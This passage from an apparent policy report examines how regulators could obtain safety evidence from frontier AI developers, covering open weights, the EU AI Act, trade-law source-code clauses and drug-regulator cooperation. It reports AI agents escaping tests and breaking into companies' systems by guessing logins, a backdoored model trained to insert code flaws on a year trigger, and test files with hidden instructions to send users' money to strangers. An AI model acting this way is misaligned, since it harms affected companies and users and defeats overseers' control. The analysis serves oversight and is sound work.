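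Tencent later dropped its restrictions and released the full version of Hy3 under Apache 2.0, a standard open licence with no territorial limits. According to VentureBeat, geographical restrictions on an earlier version had hindered adoption. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *Tencent rolls out Hy3 internationally for enterprise AI* that Tencent began selling Hy3 to international customers in August 2026 through its own cloud service and applications. A developer that publishes weights to attract paying customers has revenue to lose, so a market-access condition may influence it almost as much as it influences a closed developer. The condition has least influence on a developer that wants only prestige or is funded by its government.

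### What assessors can learn from the weights

Open weights give an assessor some of the access that the Commission would otherwise have to demand. A university in Nairobi could download Heron and repeat the April trial with the safeguards removed. It could also train Heron on biology texts to see how much more dangerous the model becomes, study its internal activity, and run it thousands of times, all without the developer watching. The university could then publish its results, which the two international scientific panels could use.

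The weights don't show how the developer made the model. The European Open Source AI Index's *HunyuanVideo* entry links to the published weights of a Tencent video model but records that the index found no sources for the model's training data. An assessor with only the weights can't see the developer's internal tests, the warnings its staff raised or the earlier versions it abandoned, and can't easily tell whether a high test score reflects ability or whether the test questions were in the training data. Even the developer has no record of misuse for copies that run on private computers.

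Training records matter especially for open models because refusals are easy to remove. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute showed in 2025 that filtering dangerous biology out of the training data gives longer-lasting protection. Their filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. An assessor could test Heron for the same resistance, but would need the developer's records to learn what the filtering had removed and what it had missed.

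Some dangers are very hard to find without such records. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when they gave it as 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. An assessor who had the weights but didn't know about the trigger could run many tests without using it.

### Do strict conditions push buyers to open models?

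Evidence about closed models is useful even to a country that can't control open ones, because open models with similar abilities tend to follow within months. The best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, were about three months behind the best closed ones on average in late 2025, according to an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group. If an open model matched Heron three months after its June release, it would be available in September. A regulator that received the April results in May would have four months to prepare hospitals and laboratories for a similar model that nobody could recall. If the regulator had to ask for the results and got them in October, the open model would already be available.

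Estimates of open models' market share vary. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, reported with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that open models handled about a third of its traffic in late 2025. Chinese open models averaged about 13% over the year. But Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that has invested in Anthropic, put open models at 11% of business use that year. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who can switch models easily, while Menlo surveyed American companies. Both figures are a year old, and OpenRouter can't count models that people run on their own machines.

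Critics of regulation often say strict rules will drive buyers to these models. The five senators who questioned the June export controls made a version of this argument in August (Office of Sen. Gillibrand). They wrote that the share price of a Chinese AI developer roughly doubled after the controls took effect. They added that after OpenAI's models broke into a company in July, the company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because leading American models refused too many of its requests.

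The share price reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' purchases. The second example is better evidence of substitution, but the American models' safeguards caused it, not a duty to disclose evidence. The senators complained about sudden restrictions under secret standards and asked for a public legal framework, so their letter is a poor argument against a predictable disclosure rule.

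Customers notice a model's price, quality and availability, and a confidential filing hardly affects these. If European customers paid Anthropic $3.3 billion in nine months, as guessed earlier, the company could recover the cost of a $100 million dossier by raising its prices about 3%. Few buyers would switch to a Chinese model over that increase, since many Chinese models are already much cheaper.

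Requiring approval could have a larger effect, because buyers may choose an open model while they wait for a decision and then stay with it. A regulator that reads the evidence and demands stronger safeguards could also cause refusals like those the July investigators met. These drawbacks may be acceptable for the sake of safety, but each customer who switches to an open model leaves the regulator knowing less about the models people use.

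The AI Act discourages some of this switching. A European firm that adopts an open model whose licence excludes the EU may become the model's provider and have to supply documents it can't produce. That should make a careful company hesitate, though a small one may not know about the rule.

### Whether the AI Act covers unreleased models

The 2026 break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models made it urgent to know whether the AI Act covers models that are not on sale. Soares reported that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model also entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test after finding information online and guessing login details.

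OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident says that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) concludes that companies can't assume that what they keep in-house falls outside the AI Act.

The fullest legal argument for this predates the incidents. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, starts from the Act's distinction between a model and a system, which is a model combined with the software and tools that let it act. The argument has four steps:

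1. The Act covers systems that a company puts into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union".
2. An internal model that writes code or runs experiments needs tools and permissions, so it is normally part of a system.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a developer that puts its own model into such a system should be treated as having placed the model on the market.
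4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply once staff in the EU start using the system.

The Act has two exemptions for research, and Pistillo reads both narrowly. The first covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo would apply it to a small model that researchers train to study deception, but not to one that helps build the next commercial product. Pistillo admits that the distinction is unclear, because general scientific findings often end up in products. The second exemption covers research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo argues that it ends when the developer's own staff start using the model for their work.

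Most law firms take the opposite view. Weil says the Act generally does not apply to a model used only internally. Quinn Emanuel notes that models used solely for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market don't count as general-purpose models under the Act. Under Recital 97, the duties should not apply to purely internal processes unless these are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights.

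The exception for essential processes could be important. The European Commission treats a model as on the market if its developer's internal use of it is essential to serving customers or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens a public chatbot's conversations for misuse would probably qualify, and one that writes most of the chatbot's code might. An escaped agent that reads Europeans' private files has plausibly affected their rights, although it would be strange for a model to first come under the Act because of such an accident.

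Pistillo's argument is fairly strong for an internal assistant that a developer's staff in Dublin use every day. It is weaker for a model that escaped from a test in California, since the exemption for testing seems to have been written for that situation. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a planned way to gather data outside a laboratory. The agents did reach the real world, but OpenAI had not planned for them to enter Hugging Face's systems.

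The Commission may have a better argument in its own guidelines. It considers a model's life to begin with the large first stage of training, and treats everything the developer later makes from that stage as the same model. The Commission could therefore argue that OpenAI's internal research model was on the market all along, but only if OpenAI built it from the same first stage as a product it sells in Europe.

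The Commission told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce risks runs from the start of that first stage until the model is retired. This helps with a model that the developer eventually sells. Once Heron is on sale, officials can ask about the April trial even though it took place before release. The duty helps much less with a model that never goes on sale. The AI Office had promised to explain how the duties apply during development, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) found no significant explanation in the guidelines.

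The AI Office's first requests to developers nevertheless covered whether their models run in environments the models can't break out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies sell other models in Europe, so they have reason to answer the AI Office even if they think the law is on their side. A developer with no European sales could more easily refuse and wait for a court to decide.

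### The incentive to keep models internal

If a condition applies only at release, a developer can avoid it by not releasing the model. Withholding a model forever is rarely worthwhile, because the developer would give up revenue from every country to avoid disclosure in one, but delaying release costs less. While Heron is unreleased, it can still write code and run experiments for its developer, so a delay costs the developer less than it would cost a drug company to delay selling a drug. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it in March 2023. A strict condition at release could lengthen such periods, when outsiders know least about the model.

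A developer could also sell what a model makes rather than the model itself. It might use Heron to design medicines, or to train a smaller, weaker model for sale. The Commission's rule about essential internal processes could cover both uses, but officials would first have to know that Heron existed.

Laws that impose duties on training or internal use, such as California's Senate Bill 53 and the proposed SAFE AI Act, avoid this problem. A developer's home state can inspect its office, question its employees and enforce a court order even if the developer sells nothing there.

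A country that only buys models could instead apply the condition to the whole company. To sell Heron there, the developer would have to report on every frontier model it had, including those it never intended to release. The EU's Code of Practice already requires a little of this. According to Pistillo, a signatory's report on a released model must describe how the developer uses that model to build or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems. If a report showed that Heron's developer was relying on a stronger, unnamed model, an official would at least know to ask about that model.

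Evidence about unreleased models is also what developers most want to keep from rivals. In the earlier example, Heron's developer gained $20 million by disclosing, after subtracting an expected loss of $20 million from leaks. If a demand for evidence about its internal models raised that expected loss to $60 million, the developer would be $20 million better off leaving the market. A buying country might do better to ask for less, such as a list of the models in internal use, what they are allowed to do and any serious incidents. That list would be worth far less to a thief than weights or training methods, and European officials would have learned about the escapes in May and July from it rather than from the news.

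## Does trade law allow evidence to be the price of entry?

Most countries that might demand evidence from a foreign developer have signed trade agreements that limit what they can demand of foreign companies. A developer can't normally enforce these agreements itself, but its home state can bring a complaint. No government appears to have done so over an AI model, so lawyers have to work from the treaty texts and disputes about other products.

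### The rule for drug data

TRIPS is the intellectual property agreement that binds members of the World Trade Organization. Under Article 39.3, a government that requires undisclosed test data before approving a drug or farm chemical must protect those data against unfair commercial use, which many countries do through data exclusivity. The government must also keep the data secret, unless it needs to disclose them to protect the public or has taken steps to stop rivals exploiting them. The negotiators evidently assumed that a government may require companies to hand over secret evidence before they sell a product.

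The rule doesn't cover AI, because it applies only to pharmaceutical and agricultural chemical products that use "new chemical entities". The April trial of the imaginary model Heron was secret and probably took considerable effort, as the rule requires, but Heron isn't a chemical product. The treaty doesn't define its key terms, according to a presentation by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Lawyers can therefore argue about how much effort is considerable, but they would struggle to argue that the rule covers a language model.

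A government can still demand the April results, since TRIPS sets a minimum level of protection for secrets and does not list what regulators may ask for. But the developer gets a weaker guarantee once it hands them over. The general trade-secret rule in Article 39.2 protects valuable secrets only from people who obtain or use them in a way "contrary to honest commercial practices", such as a breach of confidence. That rule would probably cover an official who passed Heron's test methods to a rival, but almost certainly not a regulator that collected them openly under a statute and kept them secret.

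Even for drugs, the limits on disclosure are debatable. The legal scholar Daria Kim examined whether the EMA's publication of trial reports complies with Article 39.3, and noted that most earlier debate was about whether regulators may use a company's data to approve generic copies. No AI regulator uses one developer's data to approve a rival's model, so a developer loses little by having no data exclusivity. But it does need secrecy, which depends mainly on the law of the country demanding the evidence.

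### Clauses on source code

Trade negotiators have set tighter limits on demands for source code, the instructions that programmers write. According to Brookings' *United States International Trade Commission fact-finding investigation*, some countries required companies to give access to source code in order to do business, and the US government treated this as part of forced technology transfer in China. Russia's reviews of Western security software raised the same worry.

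| Agreement | What a government may not do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| USMCA, Article 19.16 (United States, Mexico and Canada) | Require access to source code, or to an algorithm expressed in it, as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Specific investigations, inspections and similar proceedings by a regulator or court, with safeguards against leaks |
| CPTPP, Article 14.17 (a Pacific trade pact that includes Japan, Canada, Australia and the UK) | Require access to the source code of mass-market software as a condition of import, distribution, sale or use | Software used for critical infrastructure; nothing specifically for safety regulators |
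| EU–Japan, Article 8.73 | Require access to source code at all | Competition cases, enforcement of intellectual property, government purchasing |
| EU–UK, Article 207 | Require access to source code at all | The same, plus court orders and rules that protect the public safety of users online |

Each clause protects only software owned by a person or company from another country in the agreement. The EU has no such agreement with the United States or China, so these clauses don't stop the Commission from demanding weights and code from OpenAI or DeepSeek. Canada and Mexico have less freedom, because USMCA protects American developers there. Japan accepted a similar clause in a 2019 agreement with the United States. The clauses don't limit what a country can demand from its own developers.

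### A summary, a test and the weights

Suppose Heron's developer is American and Canada makes evidence a condition of sale. Canada could safely require a summary of the April trial, which tested how well novices planned one step of an experiment. It could also safely require the full results and the developer's reasons for thinking the safeguards adequate, because none of the three documents contains source code or an algorithm.

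Canada could also require the developer to let officials test Heron through an interface, by sending it requests and reading its answers. Officials would see only the model's behaviour, even if the developer had to switch off the safeguards. The developer might object that a tester could use many thousands of answers to train an imitation. That risk would be a good reason for strict confidentiality, but the source-code clause doesn't cover it.

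It is less clear that Canada could require inspection. The programs that train and run Heron are clearly source code, so Canada could not make every developer deposit them before launch. The weights are harder to classify, but they probably aren't source code, because they are billions of numbers produced by training, and no programmer wrote them or could read them as instructions.

However, USMCA also protects algorithms. The treaty text in the International Trade Administration's *Digital Trade* (2023) defines an algorithm as "a defined sequence of steps" for solving a problem or obtaining a result. A developer could argue that Heron's weights, together with the program that runs them, define such a sequence. Canada would answer that the clause protects only algorithms expressed in source code, and that the weights are stored in separate files. Canada probably has the better argument on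 the wording, but it could still lose, because the clause exists to protect valuable software secrets and the weights are the most valuable of these. Tools that show officials Heron's internal activity while the model runs would raise a milder version of the same dispute.

The three governments might settle the point themselves in their 2026 review of the agreement. ICPA's *USMCA Joint Review Tracker* lists a side letter on source code and model weights among the possible changes, but it had found no comprehensive American or Mexican proposal on digital trade in published government documents.

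### When an inspection is specific enough

If the clause protects weights, Canada has to rely on the exception for regulators, which covers "a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". *CUSMA 2026 reversing Big Tech's power grab*, from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, quotes this wording and warns that the clause could impede AI regulation.

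The American consumer group Public Citizen (2025) reads the exception as applying only once officials have opened an investigation. On that reading, officials might have to wait until a model had done documented harm, and they could struggle to justify an investigation without first seeing the code. The group adds that the clause limits audits by independent outsiders.

That reading is probably too narrow, because the exception covers inspections and examinations as well as investigations, and bank examiners and factory inspectors routinely visit companies that nobody suspects of anything. An order that requires one developer to open one model to named officials for a fixed period looks specific, even if every other developer will eventually receive one. A standing rule that all developers must deposit their code before launch does not, because treating it as specific would leave almost nothing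 of the ban. No panel has ruled on what counts as specific, so a careful regulator would send individual orders with reasons.

The exception covers only regulators and courts. Canada could probably let a regulator's appointed expert examine the code under the same duty of secrecy, but it couldn't use the exception to obtain code for a university or an international scientific panel. Canada could share a summary of test results without the exception, as far as its own secrecy laws allowed.

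Industry groups think the clauses leave governments enough room. CCIA (2025), which represents large technology companies, calls USMCA's digital commitments flexible and points out that other countries have copied many of them in their own agreements with each other. ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026), from a Washington think tank, defends protecting source code and algorithms against "forced disclosures". That argument is reasonable when a government wants to copy a product, but it has little bearing on a request for the April results, which the clause doesn't protect.

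A regulator might also avoid the USMCA clause by fining a developer that refuses inspection but letting it keep selling, since inspection would then arguably not be a condition of sale. This argument is weaker if the regulator can also remove the model from the market. It fails under the EU's agreements with Japan and the UK, which forbid demanding inspection whatever the penalty for refusing.

The CPTPP's limits are less predictable. The text reproduced in Intellectual Property Watch's *TPP Article 14.17 & Free Software* (2015) covers only mass-market software. A public chatbot surely qualifies, but a model offered to a few selected partners, as Mythos was, may not. A government can also require a developer to modify its code to comply with the law, so it might be able to order changes to code it had no right to see. The clause is also subject to the broader exceptions in the services and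 investment chapters, which may help.

If Heron's developer were British, the Commission could defend an inspection under the exception for the safety of users online. That exception fits fairly well for a chatbot that helps people plan attacks, but less well for an agent that escapes during testing. If the developer were Japanese, the Commission would have to rely on the general exceptions in the agreement with Japan and show, for example, that it needed the code to protect human life.

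### Discrimination and unnecessary burdens

Demands that involve no source code must still satisfy the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, if it applies. Under it, a government may not treat imported products worse than similar domestic ones, or favour one foreign country's products over another's. The government's rules may restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate aim, such as health, safety or national security. When officials check whether a product complies, they may ask only for the information they need, and they must protect the company's commercial interests when handling it.

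A rule can discriminate without mentioning nationality, as a dispute over clove cigarettes shows. The United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but allowed menthol cigarettes, which were mostly American. In 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled for Indonesia. A disclosure rule would be open to a similar complaint if its computing threshold were set just above the largest domestic model. A threshold based on risk is much easier to defend, even if it mainly affects American companies.

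Modest demands are more likely to pass the necessity test. A regulator can easily explain why it needs the April results to judge biological risk. If it asks for the weights, the developer's home state will ask why testing through an interface wasn't enough. A government that bans sales for three months while it reads a dossier would have to explain why requiring a filing 30 days before launch would protect the public less well.

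But this agreement covers goods, and companies mostly sell frontier models as a service that runs on their own computers. A medical scanner with a built-in model is a good. A downloaded model is harder to classify. A footnote in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Chapitre 14*, the CPTPP's French text, leaves open whether trade in digital products sent electronically counts as trade in goods or services.

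If Heron is a service, the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services applies instead. It generally forbids favouring one member's services over another's. Most of its other duties apply only in sectors that a country has promised to open. The EU made broad promises about computer services in the 1990s, but it could argue that they don't cover a system that gives biological advice. Where a promise applies, licensing rules must be transparent and no more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service. A disclosure condition that is allowed under the rules for goods would therefore probably be allowed for services too.

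Both USMCA and the CPTPP let a government take measures it "considers necessary" for its essential security. Canada could invoke this to require evidence about biological weapons. The WTO's security exceptions are narrower. In 2019, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could check whether an emergency in international relations existed. A routine disclosure rule in peacetime might not qualify.

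Winning a WTO case may also achieve little. The United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019. A losing country can therefore usually stall a ruling by appealing it.

### Tariffs against digital rules

The United States promoted source-code clauses for years, but in October 2023 the Biden administration withdrew its support for them in WTO talks on electronic commerce, saying that Congress needed room to regulate large technology companies. The text that negotiators produced in July 2024 had no source-code clause. USMCA's clause remained in force, so the change affected future agreements more than existing duties.

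President Trump has since used tariffs to pressure other countries over their digital rules. In June 2025 he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That December, the US Trade Representative threatened to restrict European service companies if the EU kept treating American ones the same way, and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target. In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on French wine over France's digital tax.

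The dispute grew that July. American lawmakers asked for a trade investigation of two EU laws, the Digital Markets Act, which covers competition, and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, and the US Trade Representative said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, 2026, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*). On 24 July Trump announced an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 and predicted "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

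Section 301 lets the US government impose tariffs on countries whose practices it finds unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory. The government makes that finding itself, so a disclosure rule could satisfy every treaty and still provoke a tariff. A trade consultant quoted in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026) says that European exporters with no connection to technology may bear the cost.

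That cost could far exceed anything at stake in an AI case. The EU exported more than €500 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point on that trade would cost over €5 billion a year, though American buyers would bear part of it. The Commission could fine Anthropic at most about $138 million in 2026.

Some new tariffs are not a response to digital rules. In November the US Trade Representative's office ruled against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods and will take comments until 5 January 2027 (Financial News, *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods*, 2026). But the final rate is still undecided, and officials in Brussels will know that when they consider fining an American developer.

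There is little sign so far that these threats have weakened the AI Act's evidence requirements. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The Trump administration had criticised European regulation, but European companies had also asked for a delay and the technical standards were late. The proposal did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission sent those developers its first formal requests a month after Trump announced the investigation.

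The July threats followed a fine, and a confidential request for test results is probably less provocative than a fine. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, American officials would receive much the same evidence, and Washington would find it harder to call such a request unreasonable.

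## Could recognition between countries carry the evidence further?

Governments don't have to obtain every document themselves. If the European Commission already has the results of the April trial of Heron, an imaginary model, Canada could accept the Commission's judgement of them or ask for a copy. Drug regulators have spent more than 30 years developing ways to share work like this. They have five main methods, and can use each on its own.

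| Method | Example in medicines | What it would mean for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Common format | The Common Technical Document, agreed in 2000 | The developer writes one report for several countries |
| Common technical requirements | Guidelines on how to run a clinical trial | Several countries accept the same design for a trial with novices |
| Accepting another country's tests or inspections | The EU-US agreement on drug factories | Canada accepts British tests of Heron's safeguards |
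| Relying on another country's assessment | The UK's fast route for drugs approved abroad | Canada reads the EU AI Office's conclusions, then makes its own decision |
| Receiving the file | The confidentiality arrangements between the FDA and the EMA | Canadian officials read the April results |

Only the last method gives a second country the evidence itself. A common format and common requirements mainly save the company work. Accepting another country's inspections or assessment also saves the second regulator work, but that regulator's officials may learn very little about the product.

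### How drug regulators agreed on one dossier

In the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a drug in the United States, Europe and Japan had to prepare three different dossiers and sometimes repeat studies. In April 1990, regulators and drug companies from the three regions founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). According to its *30th Anniversary Publication* (2021), ICH issued its guideline on the conduct of clinical trials in 1996 and its common format for arranging the dossier in 2000, ten years after it was founded.

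The format has five parts. The first contains forms and labels that differ from country to country. The other four contain the scientific evidence and are the same everywhere. The maker of Ostrel, the imaginary migraine pill, can therefore send almost the same dossier to Washington, Amsterdam and Tokyo.

The guidelines probably save companies more than the format does, because they determine which experiments a company must run. Japan's decision in 1998 to accept foreign trials followed an ICH guideline. Experts from regulators and industry draft each guideline, and all members must agree on the technical content. Regulators then consult the public, vote on the final text without the companies and put it into effect at home. By 2021 the ICH had produced 67 guidelines and had 759 experts in 34 working groups.

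The ICH never merged the regulators' decisions. In June 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, and that December the EMA's committee recommended refusing it. But the two agencies usually agree. Their staff compared 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 and found that the agencies had reached the same decision on more than 90%. Most differences arose because officials disagreed about whether a drug worked, or because one agency had seen data the other had not.

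Keeping decisions separate probably made agreement much easier, because no government had to let foreigners decide which drugs its citizens could take. The companies also wanted a deal because they were paying for the duplicate studies. The founders needed to satisfy only three regions, which together accounted for most of the world's drug sales. Much of the science was also mature, and chemists already knew, for example, how to measure whether a pill decays in warm storage.

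The drawback of the companies' help was that they were drafting rules for themselves. According to *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, industry members could chair the groups that write the guidelines until 2010–12. The ICH agreed in 2012 to give regulators the final say, and opened its membership to more countries in 2015. China's regulator joined in 2017, 27 years after the ICH was founded. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) lists 25 members and 43 observers as of June 2026.

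Before a regulator can join, it must put at least three guidelines into effect, according to SBE News's (2025) report on Nigeria's admission. These cover how long drugs keep, how factories make active ingredients and how researchers run trials. After joining, regulators adopt the guidelines and "are expected to implement them", according to EMA's *International Council on Harmonisation*.

The money saved by all this is hard to estimate. In the ICH's anniversary history, former officials and company representatives credit it with ending duplicate trials and getting drugs to patients sooner, but they give no figures. Wassim Nasabeh of the drug company Roche calls its contribution to public health "immeasurable".

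### Inspections, joint reviews and confidential files

Accepting another country's inspections took even longer than agreeing on a format. In 1998, the EU and the United States signed an agreement meant to avoid duplicate inspections of drug factories. The part on medicines never fully took effect because the FDA was not satisfied that every European inspectorate matched its own. The two sides began again in 2014, and the FDA audited each national inspectorate. When a new agreement took effect in November 2017, the FDA accepted inspections from eight EU countries. By July 2019, it accepted them from all 28.

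Each side now normally uses the other's reports on factories in the other's territory, though either can still send its own inspectors. The agreement initially left out vaccines and products made from blood plasma.

Regulators in several countries also share information about factories that make active pharmaceutical ingredients, but this wider cooperation has been patchy. RAPS's *EMA reports on international API inspection sharing effort*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, found that the regulators readily exchange inspection plans but have made only moderate progress in exchanging inspection reports. Joint inspections fell by 50% from one reporting period to the next.

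A regulator can rely on a foreign assessment without negotiating an agreement. Since January 2024 the UK has offered a fast route for drugs that regulators in Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland or the United States have already approved. The company sends the foreign regulator's assessment with its dossier, and the UK aims to decide within 60 days in simple cases and 110 in harder ones.

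Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019 with Australia and Canada, combines reliance with sharing the file. A company seeking approval for a cancer drug applies to several regulators at about the same time. The regulators discuss the evidence together, then each makes its own decision. Brazil, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland and the UK joined later. In the first year, companies submitted 60 applications to the participating regulators, typically within three weeks of applying to the FDA. The FDA took a median of 4.2 months to approve a drug, and its partners took 4.4. Patients in smaller countries gained most, because companies often apply there long after applying in the United States.

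These joint reviews depend on regulators being allowed to share confidential information. The FDA and the EU first signed confidentiality arrangements in 2003, which let them exchange unpublished information if the recipient promised in writing to protect it. In August 2017 the FDA extended this to complete inspection reports, including trade secrets, and the new inspection agreement took effect less than three months later. That order makes sense, because a regulator can hardly decide to trust foreign inspectors if it can read only redacted reports.

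### The EU model report as a common dossier

The closest thing to a common dossier for AI is the model report that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send to the AI Office. Other countries could copy its headings with almost no effort. Like the drug dossier, the report could have a shared core and a local part, where Canada might ask how well Heron's safeguards work in French.

A common format could persuade a developer to enter markets that it would otherwise abandon, as in the earlier example of five small countries. A developer might still oppose it. A common format lowers the cost of complying (*C* in the developer's calculation), but it also makes it easier for other governments to demand evidence, which raises the expected loss from copied demands (*S*). Drug companies in 1990 already had to submit dossiers in every large market, so they had nothing to lose from a common format.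 Most countries currently demand no dossier from AI developers, but developers' interest in harmonisation will probably grow as more countries pass their own rules.

The EU report also has gaps, which a common format based on it would spread to other countries. The Code requires developers to examine four main dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A government worried about children's use of chatbots would have to cover that in its local part.

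The larger problem is that the Code mostly lets developers choose their own experiments. Suppose Heron's developer gave 12 biology students an afternoon to plan one step of an experiment, while a rival gave 80 members of the public two weeks. Both would report their results under the same heading, and an official could not tell which model was more dangerous. Fixing that would take common technical requirements on, for example, who counts as a novice, how long participants get and whether the safeguards are off. Most of the ICH's work has been on setting common technical requirements for medicines.

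The AI Act lets the EU make agreements with other countries that allow their testing bodies to certify high-risk AI systems, such as some medical software. It has no equivalent provision for general-purpose models, so the AI Office can read a British test of Heron but doesn't have to accept it in place of its own.

### What the testing network has done

Government testers have begun working on common methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reported that the UK became its coordinator when the network took its present name. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions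 in AI evaluations* describes a shift in focus towards the science of testing.

The network has run three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, examined an open-weight model from Meta. The second, led by Singapore, Japan and the UK, measured how well models keep to safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

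The third and largest exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The members released its results at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. Singapore led one half of the exercise, which tested whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. Some tasks openly asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others looked innocent, but a file that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulations, so no real money could move.

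Members translated the tasks from English into eight languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Two models acted as agents, and two others judged whether the agents had behaved safely. People who knew the languages checked the verdicts. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that even in their best languages, the larger agent behaved safely in only about 57% of tasks and the smaller one in about 35%. The two judging models disagreed with the human checkers 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages.

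In the other half, testers from the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two models the same hacking exercises and varied the settings. One model's accuracy fell as the testers made its output more random, while the other's barely changed. The models also ran into faults in the testing software on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so their scores may have understated what they could do. If Canada and Japan tested Heron separately and got different results, they would first need to rule out causes such as test settings and software faults.

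The exercise concentrated on testing methods and was not meant to tell governments which models are safe. The testers hid the models' names and used mostly public test questions. They apparently needed no confidential records from a developer, so the network has shown that its members can test together, but not that they can share confidential information.

Two members, Korea and Singapore, have since jointly tested agents on 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the agents sometimes completed a task correctly but mishandled private data along the way. The whole network finished its first guide to good practice in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guide covers how to choose tests, get the best performance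 out of a model and keep proper logs. Canada's institute separately argued that evaluators should publish as much as they can but withhold dangerous test questions and successful ways around safeguards.

The closest AI equivalent of Project Orbis came earlier and involved only two countries. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before the companies released them, and published their findings. Both companies took part voluntarily.

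### Certifying countries instead of developers

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much more ambitious form of recognition. Governments would create an International AI Organization to certify countries rather than companies or models. A country would earn its certificate by supervising its own developers to an agreed minimum standard. Other countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

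The scheme borrows from aviation, shipping and the international campaign against money laundering. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks whether foreign governments supervise their airlines to international standards. In May 2021 it decided that Mexico did not, and no Mexican airline, however safe, could add routes to the United States until September 2023. Mexico changed its law and hired more inspectors to recover its rating.

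Trager and colleagues give each kind of country a reason to join. A country with leading developers could design its own regulator to protect their secrets, because foreign inspectors would mostly examine the regulator instead of the companies. A poorer country could ask the new organisation to monitor its firms, so it would not have to build an expert agency. Every member would keep its access to the others' markets.

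The most ingenious part of the plan is its enforcement. International sanctions often fail because each government hopes that others will bear the cost. Here, a country could lose its own certificate if its laws did not ban imports from uncertified countries, so governments could avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together. This works only once enough countries have joined for members to fear expulsion, which is presumably why the report suggests that a small group could begin and admit others later.

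Import bans on goods would be very hard to apply. If a carmaker in an uncertified country used Heron to write the software for its brakes, a customs officer could not tell by looking at the car. Excluding the model itself is easier, at least if the developer sells access online. Governments would also have to agree on a minimum standard, and there is still no accepted answer to how much help to a novice is too much. Trade law would have to permit the bans as well.

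Politics is a bigger obstacle. An organisation that refused a certificate to the United States would be asking its members to give up the best American models, and those members would probably lose more than the developers. The report, two of whose authors worked for Microsoft, also raises the danger that governments would use the monitoring body to obtain other countries' technology.

The plan also has a weakness for assessors who want evidence. Heron's developer would show the April results to its home regulator, and Canada would learn only that the regulator was competent. Keeping a single copy limits the risk of leaks, but neither Canadian officials nor an international panel could check the result. The members could fix this by making certification depend partly on supplying evidence to foreign assessors.

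### What the Paris Call promises

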